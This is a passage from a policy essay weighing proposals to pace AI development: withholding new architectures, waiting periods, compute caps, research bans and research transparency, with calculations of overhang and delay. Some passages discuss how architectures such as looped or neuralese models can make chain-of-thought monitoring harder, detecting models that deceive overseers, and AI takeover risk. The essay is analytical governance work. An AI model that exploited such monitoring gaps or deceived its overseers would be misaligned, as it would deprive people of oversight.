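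Ending an architecture restriction also makes safety testing harder, because testers face a more capable model and some of their existing tools may not work on it. When a compute cap ends, they face a larger model of a familiar kind. The feedback-loop argument is therefore stronger for architectures than for chips, at least if nobody has been allowed to study the new design at full size.

### Does development resume in a worse position?

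Some critics worry more about the conditions in which a jump would happen than about its size. In *Press Play To Continue*, the policy writer Leicht argues that AI development is currently in an unusually good position. Researchers have found each breakthrough about as early as the hardware allowed, so there is "little to no" compute overhang. Several private companies share the lead, and democracies control most of the supply chain. Leicht fears that development would restart without these advantages after a pause. If only the United States paused, compute, capital and talent would move to other countries.

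*contra leicht on ai pauses*, a reply published on LessWrong, objects that Leicht treats a pause as drawing a new hand of cards, when its purpose is to gain time to improve the present one. It also dismisses compute overhang as minor compared with the acceleration that will come from taking humans out of AI research. In the comments, Leicht conceded that the original essay had not developed the card-drawing idea well, and explained how it would work. A pause would hurt today's AI companies financially, but everyone would still know that advanced AI was feasible. Others would then look for ways to build it that avoided the pause movement's attention and depended less on a big supply chain, which in practice means designs that need fewer chips.

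Withholding one architecture would do far less damage of this kind. The companies would keep their customers and data centres, and investors would have little reason to leave. But Leicht's point about acting alone applies more strongly, because a foreign lab can adopt an American design just by reading about it, without moving any chips or hiring anyone.

Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, still calls it a blunder to halt AI and resume in a worse position, but says the pacing now under discussion "seems different" because it means choosing the speed of development. The essay recommends combining safety standards that developers must meet before going further with limits on resources such as compute and on how much progress developers may make at a time. A rule that bars an architecture until it passes safety tests would be one such safety standard.

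Few critics of the 2026 pacing proposals rely on overhang. Zvi lists three basic objections to a pause, none of them about overhang: coordination is too hard, the benefits of AI are too great to forgo, and AI won't become powerful enough to require one. Thompson, who opposes pacing, uses the word in nearly the opposite way. In *Frontier Overhangs*, rapid progress creates the overhangs and slowing down would reduce them, which Thompson thinks is convenient for the frontier labs. antra comes closest to the older argument but is mainly concerned with bans on training, which antra thinks could not hold for more than three or four years. One likely reason critics rarely raise overhang is that proposals to wait a few weeks or months between models would not build up much of it.

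### Net harm, or less help than expected

Critics can conclude from the overhang argument that withholding does more harm than good, or only that it helps less than it seems to. Belrose draws the stronger conclusion about pauses, expecting the overhang to add more risk than the extra research removes. Bostrom is closer to the weaker one. His working paper lists overhang among the dangers, but in its models the best choice is often to pause for months or a few years once a system capable of superintelligence exists.

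How long a bar on new architectures delays dangerous AI can depend on when AI would otherwise have become dangerous. Suppose a two-year bar stops progress completely, and developers then need six months to return to the old trend. If AI would have become dangerous after one year without the bar, it now does so shortly after the bar ends, a delay of more than a year. If it would have become dangerous after three years, it still does so after three years, because developers have already returned to the old trend.

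The weak conclusion follows from this alone. It requires that unused improvements accumulate, that the restriction ends, and that developers then catch up at least partly. It holds whether or not sudden rises are especially dangerous, and even if developers don't adopt everything at once. If they recovered only half the lost ground, the delay would still be shorter than the restriction.

The strong conclusion requires all four premises and a comparison of harms and benefits. It is most convincing when the danger is three years away. Safety researchers then have three years with or without the bar, but the bar makes them spend most of that time on weaker models. This does harm only if researchers learn less from the weaker models, or if the quick climb at the end leaves too little time for testing. If catching up took as long as gradual progress would have taken, testers would have just as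 much time with the models in between. When the danger is one year away, critics must show that the harm from the jump outweighs the benefit of a year of extra preparation. Belrose asserts this about pauses but does not support it with a calculation.

The weak conclusion has better evidence behind it. Lifland reports that the AI Futures Project's forecasting model projects a median delay to dangerous capabilities of only two to three days if a lab postpones pretraining its next model by six weeks while continuing its research, as Anthropic is doing. Lifland considers that estimate slightly too low. Waiting periods look much more effective, because they apply again to each new model and slow the research itself. If every improved model had to wait 60 to 90 days before helping with AI research, the same forecast has full automation of that research arriving about two months later, and automation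 of nearly all white-collar work three and a half to five months later. Based on these results, Lifland asks for longer waiting periods.

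## The case that the delay is worth the jump it stores

Defenders of withholding can accept that a jump may follow if safety research done during the delay lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than the jump raises it. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes about this in a personal capacity, argues that safety work takes time at every stage of development. Before developers build a new generation of AI systems, someone has to work out how to keep it under human control, and developers who don't wait for the answer may lose control of it. He thinks opponents of restraint often avoid this point. If they admit that slowing down may turn out to be the only way to survive, and still refuse to do it, he thinks their position for that case amounts to "our plan is to die."

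Carlsmith counts overhang among the ways restraint could backfire, because society would not have adapted to the built-up progress. But the essay gives more space to the risks that restraint could concentrate power in a few hands and that democracies could lose ground to authoritarian states. It quantifies the harm of delay but not the harm of a jump.

### What a year of delay has to buy

Delay does harm even if no jump follows. Safe superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, might cure most diseases and help to prevent wars and pandemics. In each year without it, people die whom it could have saved, and civilisation still risks destroying itself in ways unrelated to AI. Carlsmith puts the first harm at 0.75% a year, from about 60 million deaths in a population of about 8 billion. He puts the risk of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI, which would kill everyone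 or permanently ruin humanity's prospects, at 0.1% a year. That is roughly 10% a century, rounded up from an estimate of about 6% by the philosopher Toby Ord.

Suppose safe superintelligence would remove both risks completely. Carlsmith estimates that a year of delay is then worth it if safety research in that year cuts the risk from misaligned AI by at least 0.1 to 1 percentage point. The low end applies to someone who cares mainly about whether humanity survives, and the high end to someone who cares mainly about the people alive today.

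A short calculation shows why the required cut is close to the background risk. Let p be the chance that launching superintelligence now ends in catastrophe, m the background risk for a year, and d the amount by which a year of safety work lowers p. The chance of getting safely to superintelligence is then

launch now: 1 − p

launch in a year: (1 − m) × (1 − p + d)

Waiting is better if d is greater than m(1 − p)/(1 − m). With p at 20% and m at 0.75%, launching now has an 80% chance of success. Waiting a year to cut p by one percentage point raises that chance to 0.9925 × 81%, or 80.4%. The smallest cut that justifies the wait is about 0.6 percentage points, so Carlsmith's range is slightly cautious.

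Carlsmith thinks safety research could easily achieve such cuts, "maybe not for decades, but at least for years." The first years of delay are the most valuable because researchers solve the easiest problems first. Those years are also the easiest to get. Carlsmith doubts that governments could police algorithmic research for decades, since a secret project needs fewer chips every year. But he thinks a large coalition of countries could hold back dangerous AI for at least a few years.

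Nobody has measured how many percentage points of risk a year of safety research removes, so the claim that it could easily remove one rests on judgement. The claim is plausible if the risk starts at 20% or more. If the risk starts at 1%, research cannot remove a point a year for long. Carlsmith criticises advocates of restraint who would wait even at that level of risk, or who would resume only after something like a formal proof of safety. The background risk could also rise during the delay if AI makes biological weapons easier to build, or fall if today's AI tools help to defend against them.

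These figures also assume an ideal delay, which every developer follows and which ends when it should. A sudden jump is one of the things that can go wrong otherwise.

### Why Bostrom would wait less

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts only the interests of people now alive and asks how long they should want to wait. In the simplest model, each person has a constant yearly chance of dying, m₀, which falls to m₁ after a successful launch. Safety work removes a constant fraction g of the remaining AI risk each year, which makes the continuous rate of decline r = −ln(1 − g). If the risk starts at p₀, the wait that maximises life expectancy is

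t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

or zero if that comes out negative. Bostrom sets m₀ at 1/40, or 2.5% a year, and m₁ at 1/1,400, the rate at which healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries die.

With a starting risk of 20% and safety work that removes a fifth of the remaining risk each year, the best wait is 3.2 years, and the risk at launch is 9.8%. After that, another year of waiting would lose more to ordinary deaths than it would save by lowering the risk. Very fast safety progress shortens the best wait because the work is soon done, and very slow progress shortens it because waiting achieves little. In most of the settings Bostrom tries, the best delay is a single-digit number of years or none.

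Much of the gap between Bostrom and Carlsmith comes from the annual death rate. Bostrom gets 2.5% by assuming that people have 40 years left on average and face the same risk of dying in each of them. But the risk rises steeply with age, and about 0.75% of the world's population dies each year. Carlsmith calls Bostrom's figure too high, "importantly so", but hadn't fully traced why the two figures differ. Carlsmith's figure is better for a delay of a few years, because the comparison depends on how many people will die during those years.

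If m₀ is 0.75% and everything else in the example stays the same, the best wait grows from 3.2 years to 8.6, and the risk at launch falls to 2.9%.

Bostrom leaves future generations for a later paper, while Carlsmith thinks that ignoring them in a decision about humanity's survival would be a glaring moral omission. Someone who cares only about whether humanity survives would replace the death rate in the formula with the existential risk of 0.1% a year. If success removes that risk entirely, the formula gives a wait of 17 years. But it assumes that researchers keep removing a fifth of the remaining risk every year, which would be remarkable over 17 years.

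Even so, both think a delay of a few years can be worthwhile when the risk starts high and research is bringing it down.

### A break-even condition for withheld architectures

Withholding an architecture adds two complications to these models. Some of the safety work done on the old design may be useless on the new one, and the restriction may end in a jump. Withholding is worthwhile if

yearly risk reduction × carry-over × years > chance of a sudden end × added risk of the jump + background risk × years

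Carry-over is the share of the delay's risk reduction that still holds once developers switch to the new design. The added risk of the jump is the extra chance of catastrophe when the stored gain arrives at once instead of gradually. If the delay has a planned, gradual end, this added risk is zero.

These numbers are illustrative. Suppose safety research removes 2 percentage points of risk a year and the delay lasts 3 years. The delay has a 50% chance of ending suddenly, which would add 4 points of risk. Background risk is 0.1 points a year.

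| | 50% carry-over | 20% carry-over |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from safety work | 2 × 0.5 × 3 = 3.0 | 2 × 0.2 × 3 = 1.2 |
| Cost of the jump | 0.5 × 4 = 2.0 | 0.5 × 4 = 2.0 |
| Background risk | 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 | 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 |
| Balance | 3.0 against 2.3 | 1.2 against 2.3 |

With these numbers, withholding is worthwhile if more than 38% of the safety work carries over. Someone who cares mainly about people now alive would replace the background risk of 0.1 with 0.75. The downsides of withholding then total 4.25 points, and 71% of the work would have to carry over.

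The years in the condition measure how much later dangerous AI arrives, which can be far less than how long the restriction lasts. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a threefold improvement equals about 13 months of algorithmic progress. A lab that does without it falls about 13 months behind where it would have been, or less if it is also adding chips. That lag stays the same whether the restriction lasts two years or ten.

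The delay and the jump are two measures of the same stored gain, so a defender of withholding cannot promise a long delay with only a small jump. The three-year delay in the example would require a stored gain of more than twentyfold, which probably means withholding most algorithmic progress and not just one design.

This also changes how long a restriction should last. Suppose the 4 points of added risk build up evenly over the three years, as more improvements go unused. Each year of delay then adds about 0.77 points of risk, 0.67 from the jump and 0.1 from background risk. With 50% carry-over, safety work that removes 2 points in the first year gives a lasting reduction of 1 point, which is more than the delay adds. But if the easy problems go first and research removes only 1 point in the second year, the lasting reduction is 0.5, which is less than the delay adds. In that case, the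 lab should hold the improvements back for one year and then start to use them. Carlsmith's point that the first years are the most valuable therefore supports keeping restrictions short as well as having them.

The easiest way to improve the balance may be to make a sudden end to withholding less likely. If the chance of a sudden end falls from 50% to 10%, the downside falls from 2.3 points to 0.7, and withholding is worthwhile even with 20% carry-over. Carlsmith warns against picturing restraint as one long pause after which the race suddenly resumes. The alternative is a safety standard that applies again at each new level of capability and that developers can realistically meet.

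Bostrom reaches a similar view with a model in which nobody knows at first how dangerous the system is. Researchers run a new test each time their work has cut the risk by another 20%, and a more dangerous system is more likely to fail each test. The tests are good at detecting a very dangerous system but poor at telling a 10% risk from a 20% one. Even so, launching early after good results and late after bad ones does better than any launch date fixed in advance. For architectures, this favours releasing each design when it passes its tests over releasing them all when a law expires.

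### How much safety work carries over

No study gives a percentage for carry-over, but two from 2025 bear on it. In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Wenquan Lu and colleagues tried existing interpretability tools on the looped model Huginn. One of these, the logit lens, translates a model's intermediate vectors into the words they would produce if the model stopped there. The group gave Huginn arithmetic problems and looked for intermediate results appearing in the loop before the final answer, as they would in written working. They found little sign of this. How readable the vectors were also depended heavily on the layer of the loop and the decoding method. A tool developed on ordinary transformers still ran on the looped one, but researchers could no longer rely on its results.

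Junxuan Wang and colleagues had more encouraging results in *Towards Universality*, which compares transformers with Mamba, an architecture that keeps a running summary of the text instead of looking back at every earlier token. They used sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into features that people can try to interpret, and found that most features in one kind of model had a close counterpart in the other. Mamba's mechanism for continuing a repeated pattern also resembled the transformer's, although Mamba stored the information about each word one position later.

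This suggests that knowledge about models carries over better than the tools do. Researchers had to fit a new autoencoder to Mamba, but they knew roughly what to look for. Both studies used small models, and neither tested whether anyone could catch a model trying to deceive its overseers, so they are weak evidence about frontier systems.

Monitoring methods seem to differ in the same way. Astra was harder to monitor through its reasoning but easier through its actions, though architecture may not have been the cause. Monitoring a model's actions should depend less on the model's architecture than reading its reasoning does, and so should sandboxes, access controls and protection against theft. Carry-over of 20% looks too pessimistic for a design like Astra, which loops only a little. It could be about right for a design that reasons entirely in internal vectors, if developers had relied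 mainly on reading chains of thought.

Some preparation would carry over completely to a new architecture. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want to use a halt in AI development to make people more intelligent, so that they can solve the alignment problem. Smarter researchers would be useful whatever the architecture. But Carlsmith expects enhancing people's intelligence to take more than a decade, far longer than anyone is likely to withhold a design.

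### Do safety researchers need the withheld design?

The surest way to raise carry-over is to let safety researchers work on the new design while it is still withheld from other uses. In his 2024 essay *The Checklist*, on what an AI company must do to develop AI safely, Sam Bowman argues that safety work depends largely on access to frontier technology, and he lists missing a major paradigm change among the ways to lose that access. Bostrom expects only moderate safety progress before the first system with general human-level ability, partly because researchers don't yet know which algorithms and architectures it will use.

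Researchers don't always need a frontier model to study an architecture. Lu and colleagues learned about looped transformers from a model that anyone can download. A developer who withholds a design could train small versions of it for outside researchers, who could adapt their tools before the restriction ends. The researchers would still miss problems that appear only at full size.

Full access requires a use ban, which leaves a finished model ready for release. annawang (2026) accepts that trade-off in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*. Under the proposal, a developer would file a digital fingerprint of each new checkpoint (a saved version of the model) with an auditor, and for a fixed number of days afterwards could use the checkpoint only for safety testing. The wait would start at 10 days and could rise to 90, because some faults, such as those in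 long tasks or large groups of agents, take longer to appear.

annawang considered blocking the training of the next checkpoint as well but decided against it. One reason was that delaying training creates an algorithmic overhang. The other was that developers would offer fewer checkpoints for testing if each one stopped their work.

So defenders have good reason to prefer use bans to training caps, since nearly all the safety work carries over under a use ban. The drawback is that if a use ban ends suddenly, safety researchers get no extra time while developers scale up.

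### Is time worth more later?

The carry-over problem is part of a larger objection that safety researchers make more progress in a year near the end of development, when they have stronger models to study. Bostrom builds this into a second model, in which safety progress is moderate until systems with general human-level ability exist. Researchers can then study these systems and use them to help with the research, so progress becomes very fast for some weeks or months. Bostrom calls this burst a "safety windfall". The pace stays high for perhaps another year before it slows.

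Suppose, for illustration, that the risk starts at 20% and early safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. Three years of early work would lower the risk to 14.6%. If work on the finished system removes risk faster, at a rate of 70% of the remaining risk per year, six months of it would lower the risk from 20% to 11%. In that case, six months of work at the end lowers the risk more than three years of early work.

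In many of Bostrom's scenarios, it is therefore best to reach human-level AI sooner than developers otherwise would and to pause only then. Anyone who accepts this has a reason to oppose withholding designs early on, even if no jump would follow. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* similarly objects that pauses do not maximise the time spent in the critical range of capabilities. It favours adjustable limits on research compute combined with a tax on deploying the most capable systems.

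One reply is that AI systems can do safety research during the delay. Carlsmith strongly emphasizes this because human safety researchers are few and slow. If AI does most of the work, a year of delay produces far more research than a year of human effort would, but the length of the delay still matters. For this to work, the restriction would have to give safety researchers access to capable models and enough computing power to run them.

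This reply works better for withheld architectures than for a general pause, because models of the old design keep improving, so safety teams can use better AI researchers every year. These are also the models whose behaviour people know best how to check, which matters if those models are to examine something less familiar.

However, the same models can also work on capabilities. Unless a rule reserves some of them for safety, developers may use most of their new AI labour to find better designs, which would add to the overhang. Lifland calls the companies' plans to speed up safety research with AI "nebulous", and doubts that even with such help anyone is only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence. If Lifland is right, the yearly reduction in risk may be small while withholding is feasible.

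Whether time is worth more later also depends on whether anyone will be able to slow down then. Competitors may have caught up by that time, and companies would have a more valuable product to give up. A developer who skips an early delay hoping for a better one later may get neither. This supports withholding designs now only if the early delay doesn't make people less willing to accept a later one. Bostrom warns that it might, if they decide the first was pointless.

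### How much delay the current proposals buy

The leading proposal of late 2026 is meant to put the delay where it is most valuable, right after a new model is built. In September, Amodei (2026) called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slower improvement in capabilities "so that risk prevention has time to keep up." In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, but proposes laws to govern the pace.

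One of them is the waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could lengthen substantially. Like Anthropic's own 14-day version, it restricts only the use of a new model for capabilities research. Anthropic can therefore use the new model for safety research immediately, which gives that research a two-week head start. Amodei says the wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

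Lifland's estimates cover the automation of AI research and of white-collar work. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence.

| Waiting period | Full automation of AI research | Nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months later | 3.5 to 5 months later | 126 days later (for 60 days) |
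| 14 days | about 2 weeks later | about 4 weeks later | 37 days later |

The two sets of results agree well, but they come from the same model and so don't confirm each other. They are also generous, because Lifland assumes that the longer wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement, while Amodei's proposal covers only significantly more capable models.

Repeated waits delay a lab by less than their total length because it continues its research during each one, using its previous model, which is only slightly worse. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, supposes that Anthropic needs six more generations of Claude once AI starts to improve itself. Six waits of 14 days come to 84 days, but Gould and Bostock find a delay of only 37.

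Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two before critical capabilities arrive could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock conclude that the waiting period would not provide that time. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is much harsher, likening the 14-day wait to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Lifland is more favorable, calling the 14 days "non-negligible" and useful as practice. The AI Futures Project has also raised the idea of a far longer lag, with only models at least nine months old allowed to help with AI research.

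Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining gains only two to three days, because pretraining can then use whatever the company's researchers found during the delay.

In the illustrative terms used above, where safety work removes 2 points of risk a year, the 126 days from a 60-day wait would remove about 0.7 points if all the work carries over. The 37 days would remove 0.2 points, and the pretraining delay about 0.01. These gains are small, but the drawbacks are smaller, since background risk over 126 days is about 0.03 points and a two-month wait adds very little to a later jump. If Bostrom is right about the windfall, these days are also worth more than the average day of safety research.

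All these measures hold back whole models, whatever their design. A rule against one architecture would let a lab use each new model of the old design immediately, but would keep the lab behind for as long as the rule lasted. At the recent pace of algorithmic progress, and with no growth in chips, withholding a design worth a factor of 1.4 would cause about the same 126-day delay. But the forecasts cover a period when AI does much of the research and progress is far faster. A four-month delay would then require withholding a design worth a good deal more, and the jump when the rule ended would be larger too.

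## Proposals to slow or open up architecture research itself

Developers can stockpile a design only after someone has found it, so some proposals target the research rather than the finished design. Governments could ban research into better architectures, limit the chips labs can use for it, or require labs to publish what they find.

### Banning the research

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a treaty that includes a research ban. A coalition led by the United States and China would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. The treaty would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers would need approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and could do smaller ones freely. The ceiling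 is below what developers had reached by early 2025, since DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Owners would also have to place any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips in a monitored facility.

Article VIII of the treaty then restricts research on new training methods for general-purpose AI that would bring models much closer to superintelligence or sharply reduce the compute they need. It also covers research on ways to train outside monitored facilities, more efficient AI chips and better ways of making them. An international office would decide which of this work may continue under supervision and which must stop. Member states could not fund, teach or publish the prohibited work. Researchers could still build AI for a specific purpose, such as medical diagnosis. But the article would restrict research on a much more efficient general-purpose architecture even if that architecture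 were also easier to oversee.

Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea" but think that limits on compute fail without them. They assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ FLOP today would need only 10²² in a little over four years. At the rate of 3.5 times a year in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), this would take less than four years. Nobody would have to approve a 10²² FLOP run, and 16 H100s could finish it in about a week. Inspectors would have to keep lowering their thresholds until they were watching home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider wrong even if possible.

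Steady progress would give some warning, but a sudden advance might not. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut compute needs by a factor of 7.2, a gain equal to about two years of ordinary progress. Another design like that, or an approach outside deep learning that needs far less compute, could make the thresholds obsolete almost immediately.

Inspectors can find a data centre by its size and power use, but a new architecture may exist only in a few people's heads, so enforcing a research ban would require monitoring researchers. Under the draft, American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, keep track of where they work and place auditors in organisations that used to do AI research. Whistleblowers could get asylum. Inspectors would also check that approved training runs use only approved methods, because an unfamiliar method would be evidence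 of illegal research.

Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential. Governments could plausibly watch that many people, but millions more know the basics of the field. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to notice a large secret project, but admit that work on a new kind of AI "might only involve a few researchers and commonly available hardware."

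The compute limits give some protection against such a group. Sixteen H100s need about two years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP, so a secret design would have to be far more efficient than today's to be dangerous on unmonitored hardware.

Scher and colleagues answer the charge that these proposals invite authoritarian abuse by arguing that the present course is worse, since it could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of superintelligence. This will persuade only readers who think superintelligence is coming fairly soon. They also point out that governments already inspect nuclear plants and restrict the publication of nuclear research. That precedent applies less well to AI, because a bomb design is useless without uranium or plutonium, while anyone can buy a few chips. Its legal basis is also uncertain. Scher and colleagues note that the US government dropped the 1979 case in which the Supreme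 Court might have ruled on whether automatic secrecy for nuclear information violates free speech.

Scher and colleagues wanted to stop AI progress before models could do much AI research themselves, and as of August 2025 they thought existing models were not obviously capable of that. This part of the draft is now dated, because labs use their models to help build the next ones. A research ban would therefore have to cover what existing models are working on, and Scher and colleagues expected this monitoring to be more invasive.

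### Rationing the chips

If architecture research needs a lot of compute, governments could slow it by limiting chips, without restricting researchers directly. Barnett (2025) tested this idea on past innovations in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*. Barnett, who also co-wrote the draft treaty, listed 36 pretraining improvements used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, ranging from new architectures to methods for spreading training over many chips. For each one, Barnett added up the compute for every model trained in the original paper and estimated the speed of the hardware.

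A cap at the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would have stopped only about half of these innovations, and so would a limit of eight H100s. A quarter of the innovations took almost no training compute, because they perform the same mathematics more efficiently and researchers could check them without training a whole model.

Inventing the transformer took very little compute. The experiments used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on one machine with eight chips, which together were less than a tenth as fast as a single H100. The draft treaty would let anyone do a training run with 250 times that much compute without asking permission, so its compute limits would not have prevented the transformer, although its research ban might have.

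Barnett's totals leave out failed experiments and most of the later work that tested the innovations at scale, so the researchers used more compute than he counts, but researchers under a cap would also use their compute more carefully. The compute used to develop innovations grew about 2.5 times a year. If the trends continue, a typical innovation will take about 10²⁴ FLOP and 1,000 H100s in 2028, and a cap would then stop more of them. Barnett still concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically and that governments would probably need legal measures as well.

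Tests at scale are especially important for scale-dependent designs such as the transformer. A cap would probably hinder researchers more in finding out which new architectures work than in thinking of them.

The cap that the AI Futures Project proposed in November 2026 would leave labs with far more than eight chips. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that an AI company use at most 15% of its compute for capabilities research, which includes training more capable models, experiments on algorithms, and any safety work that also improves capabilities. In an example with a slightly looser cap, a company cuts capabilities research from 64% of its compute to 19% and raises the share for customers from 19% to 51%. Companies would log their computing jobs, sort them by purpose and publish the totals, and an independent auditor would check them.

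Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, by a year. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover. They would use the year to put something more durable in place, such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's agreement or their own group's Plan A.

A cap on the percentage of compute a company uses for research does not limit the total amount. If a company starts at 64% and doubles its chips every year, a 15% cap will allow it more research compute than it started with after just over two years, though still much less than it would have used without the cap.

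Barnett's findings suggest that a cap would miss ideas that take little computation to develop. *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) drafts a definition for use in caps like this one, and it treats activities that need little computation as negligible. That is reasonable if progress at the frontier now depends on expensive experiments, as the rising costs suggest, but it would have been a bad mistake in 2017.

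A cap might also encourage research that needs little compute. A company with a million H100s could still use 150,000 of them for capabilities research, enough for 150 projects of the size Barnett forecasts for 2028. Its researchers would get the most from that allowance by choosing projects that use little of it. Barnett warns that strict caps could push research towards innovations that take little compute to develop and suit models that take little compute to train. Such innovations make monitoring chips less effective.

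Compute is easier to audit than ideas, but a company could still hide some of it or mislabel its work. Larsen and Dean admit that their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, and argue that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all the company's compute, a company that reports 15% could be using 21%. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly every other restriction needs such audits, including a waiting period for new models, because a lab could break the rule on unmonitored chips. Larsen and Dean make the same point about a promise to avoid neuralese.

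Cutting capabilities research may not be necessary. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a lab that divides its compute between capabilities, safety and customers. If the lab takes extra safety compute early and only from customers, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% when the initial risk is lower. Cutting capabilities research as well improves these results by less than one percentage point. Taking compute only from customers does not delay any capability, so it would not lead to a sudden jump in capabilities later. But the results depend on the model's assumption about how much a given amount of compute improves safety.

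The AI Futures Project's *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) rates a compute cap as about as good as waiting periods or slightly better, and ideally would have both. A cap slows research immediately, while waiting periods help later by making labs use older models for research.

### Publishing the research

Plan A, the AI Futures Project's preferred long-term policy, would make nearly all frontier research public. The project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, presents the plan as a scenario in which the United States and China reach a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040. Both countries can see all the research. If one dislikes something a lab is doing, they discuss it and may agree to ban it. *Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) calls this transparency the "beating heart" of the plan.

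Under the *AI 2040 transparency plan*, labs would train models and run experiments in special data centres. Anyone could see the code and the models' chains of thought, and could buy computing time there to run their own experiments. The weights and much of the training data would stay secret. To protect them, each data centre would send out only about one megabyte per second in total, and the public would get a copy of everything it sent.

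A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, would take more than three weeks to get out at that speed. The code for a new architecture could get out in less than a second. The plan can therefore protect a finished model from theft, but it is not meant to protect the architecture.

Plan A predicts that labs would have less reason to hoard discoveries, or even to look for some of them. A company's lead now depends largely on its algorithms. Even if its researchers would rather keep models' reasoning readable, it has a reason to work on neuralese because a competitor may get there first. Under Plan A, the company would see immediately if a competitor made a serious attempt, and competitors would immediately get anything it discovered. Developing neuralese would make its models harder to monitor without giving it a lead. Government audits would not have the same effect if the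 results stayed secret, because a company could still hope for a private advantage and would have a reason to persuade the auditors that neuralese was harmless.

Outsiders learned of Astra's recurrent depth only through a leak. Under Plan A, they could have tested the design themselves while OpenAI was developing it. Governments could then have banned deep loops and allowed shallow ones. Governments could also permit a new architecture that was more efficient and easier to interpret, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's treaty would probably forbid.

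But publication might also speed up research. In the discussion under the AI Futures Project's announcement, one critic points out that Google freely published the transformer, and argues that most technical progress comes from people giving their insights away. To prevent this, Plan A would combine incentives with direct government limits on algorithmic progress, and most improvement would come from larger training runs. In *Our response to Seb Krier on Plan A*, the AI Futures Project concedes that such limits are harder to set up as market-based rules than its other proposals, several of which are cap-and-trade schemes.

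A more serious problem is that publication gives every new design to governments that may later break the deal. The transparency plan accepts this and offers very rough estimates of how much algorithmic progress would leak:

| Arrangement | Share that leaks |
|---|---|
| Nearly all research is public | 67% |
| Researchers work at secure sites, and the public gets redacted reports | 47% |
| Researchers cannot leave the sites or send information out | 14% |

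For architectures, the share that leaks under the first two arrangements is probably higher than these averages, because a researcher can memorise a design but not a huge dataset.

Plan A recommends publishing architecture research, even though secret projects could use it, because it considers bad regulation the greater danger. If only a few officials and company employees can see the research, they may miss faults that outside experts would catch. The plan's main protection against leaks is to prevent labs from developing new algorithms. It therefore needs a milder version of the draft treaty's research restrictions, with some of the same problems of definition and enforcement.

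The critic in the discussion wants the opposite, which is to make spreading advanced AI research a serious crime. One of the plan's authors replies that this would have some benefits but would probably make it harder for the public to judge the risks of AI, on top of the usual harms of restricting speech. Another participant asks how a deal could survive if only the American and Chinese governments knew an extremely efficient algorithm, since each could run it secretly. The critic agrees that this would still be very bad, and values secrecy mainly for the delay.

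### What remains if a proposal collapses after three years

Suppose each arrangement holds for three years and then collapses. Labs would have different things in reserve:

| Proposal | Known but unused designs | Unused compute |
|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty | Few, mostly old designs and accidental or secret discoveries | At least 10 to 100 times the largest permitted run |
| 15% cap | Candidates that labs could not afford to test at scale | About 4 times the permitted research compute |
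| Plan A | Designs that governments saw and banned | Depends on how far the deal limited training runs |

The treaty would mostly stop the search for new designs, so researchers would later have to restart it. Governments would hold a few designs, because the treaty requires them to set up secure channels for reporting and containing accidental discoveries. The compute overhang would be much larger, because the treaty lets owners keep their chips and, by Barnett's figures, developers trained frontier models in 2025 with 10 to 100 times the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a country breaking the treaty might therefore move quickly, and would allow limits on chip production to keep the stock of chips from growing too much. But with few new algorithms, the first large runs would produce models much like those already in use when the treaty began.

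Under the 15% cap, labs would already be using the designs they had tested. If a lab went from 15% back to 64%, it would have 4.3 times as much compute for capabilities research and could start testing the untested ones. It would have to take those chips from paying customers, which might slow the change.

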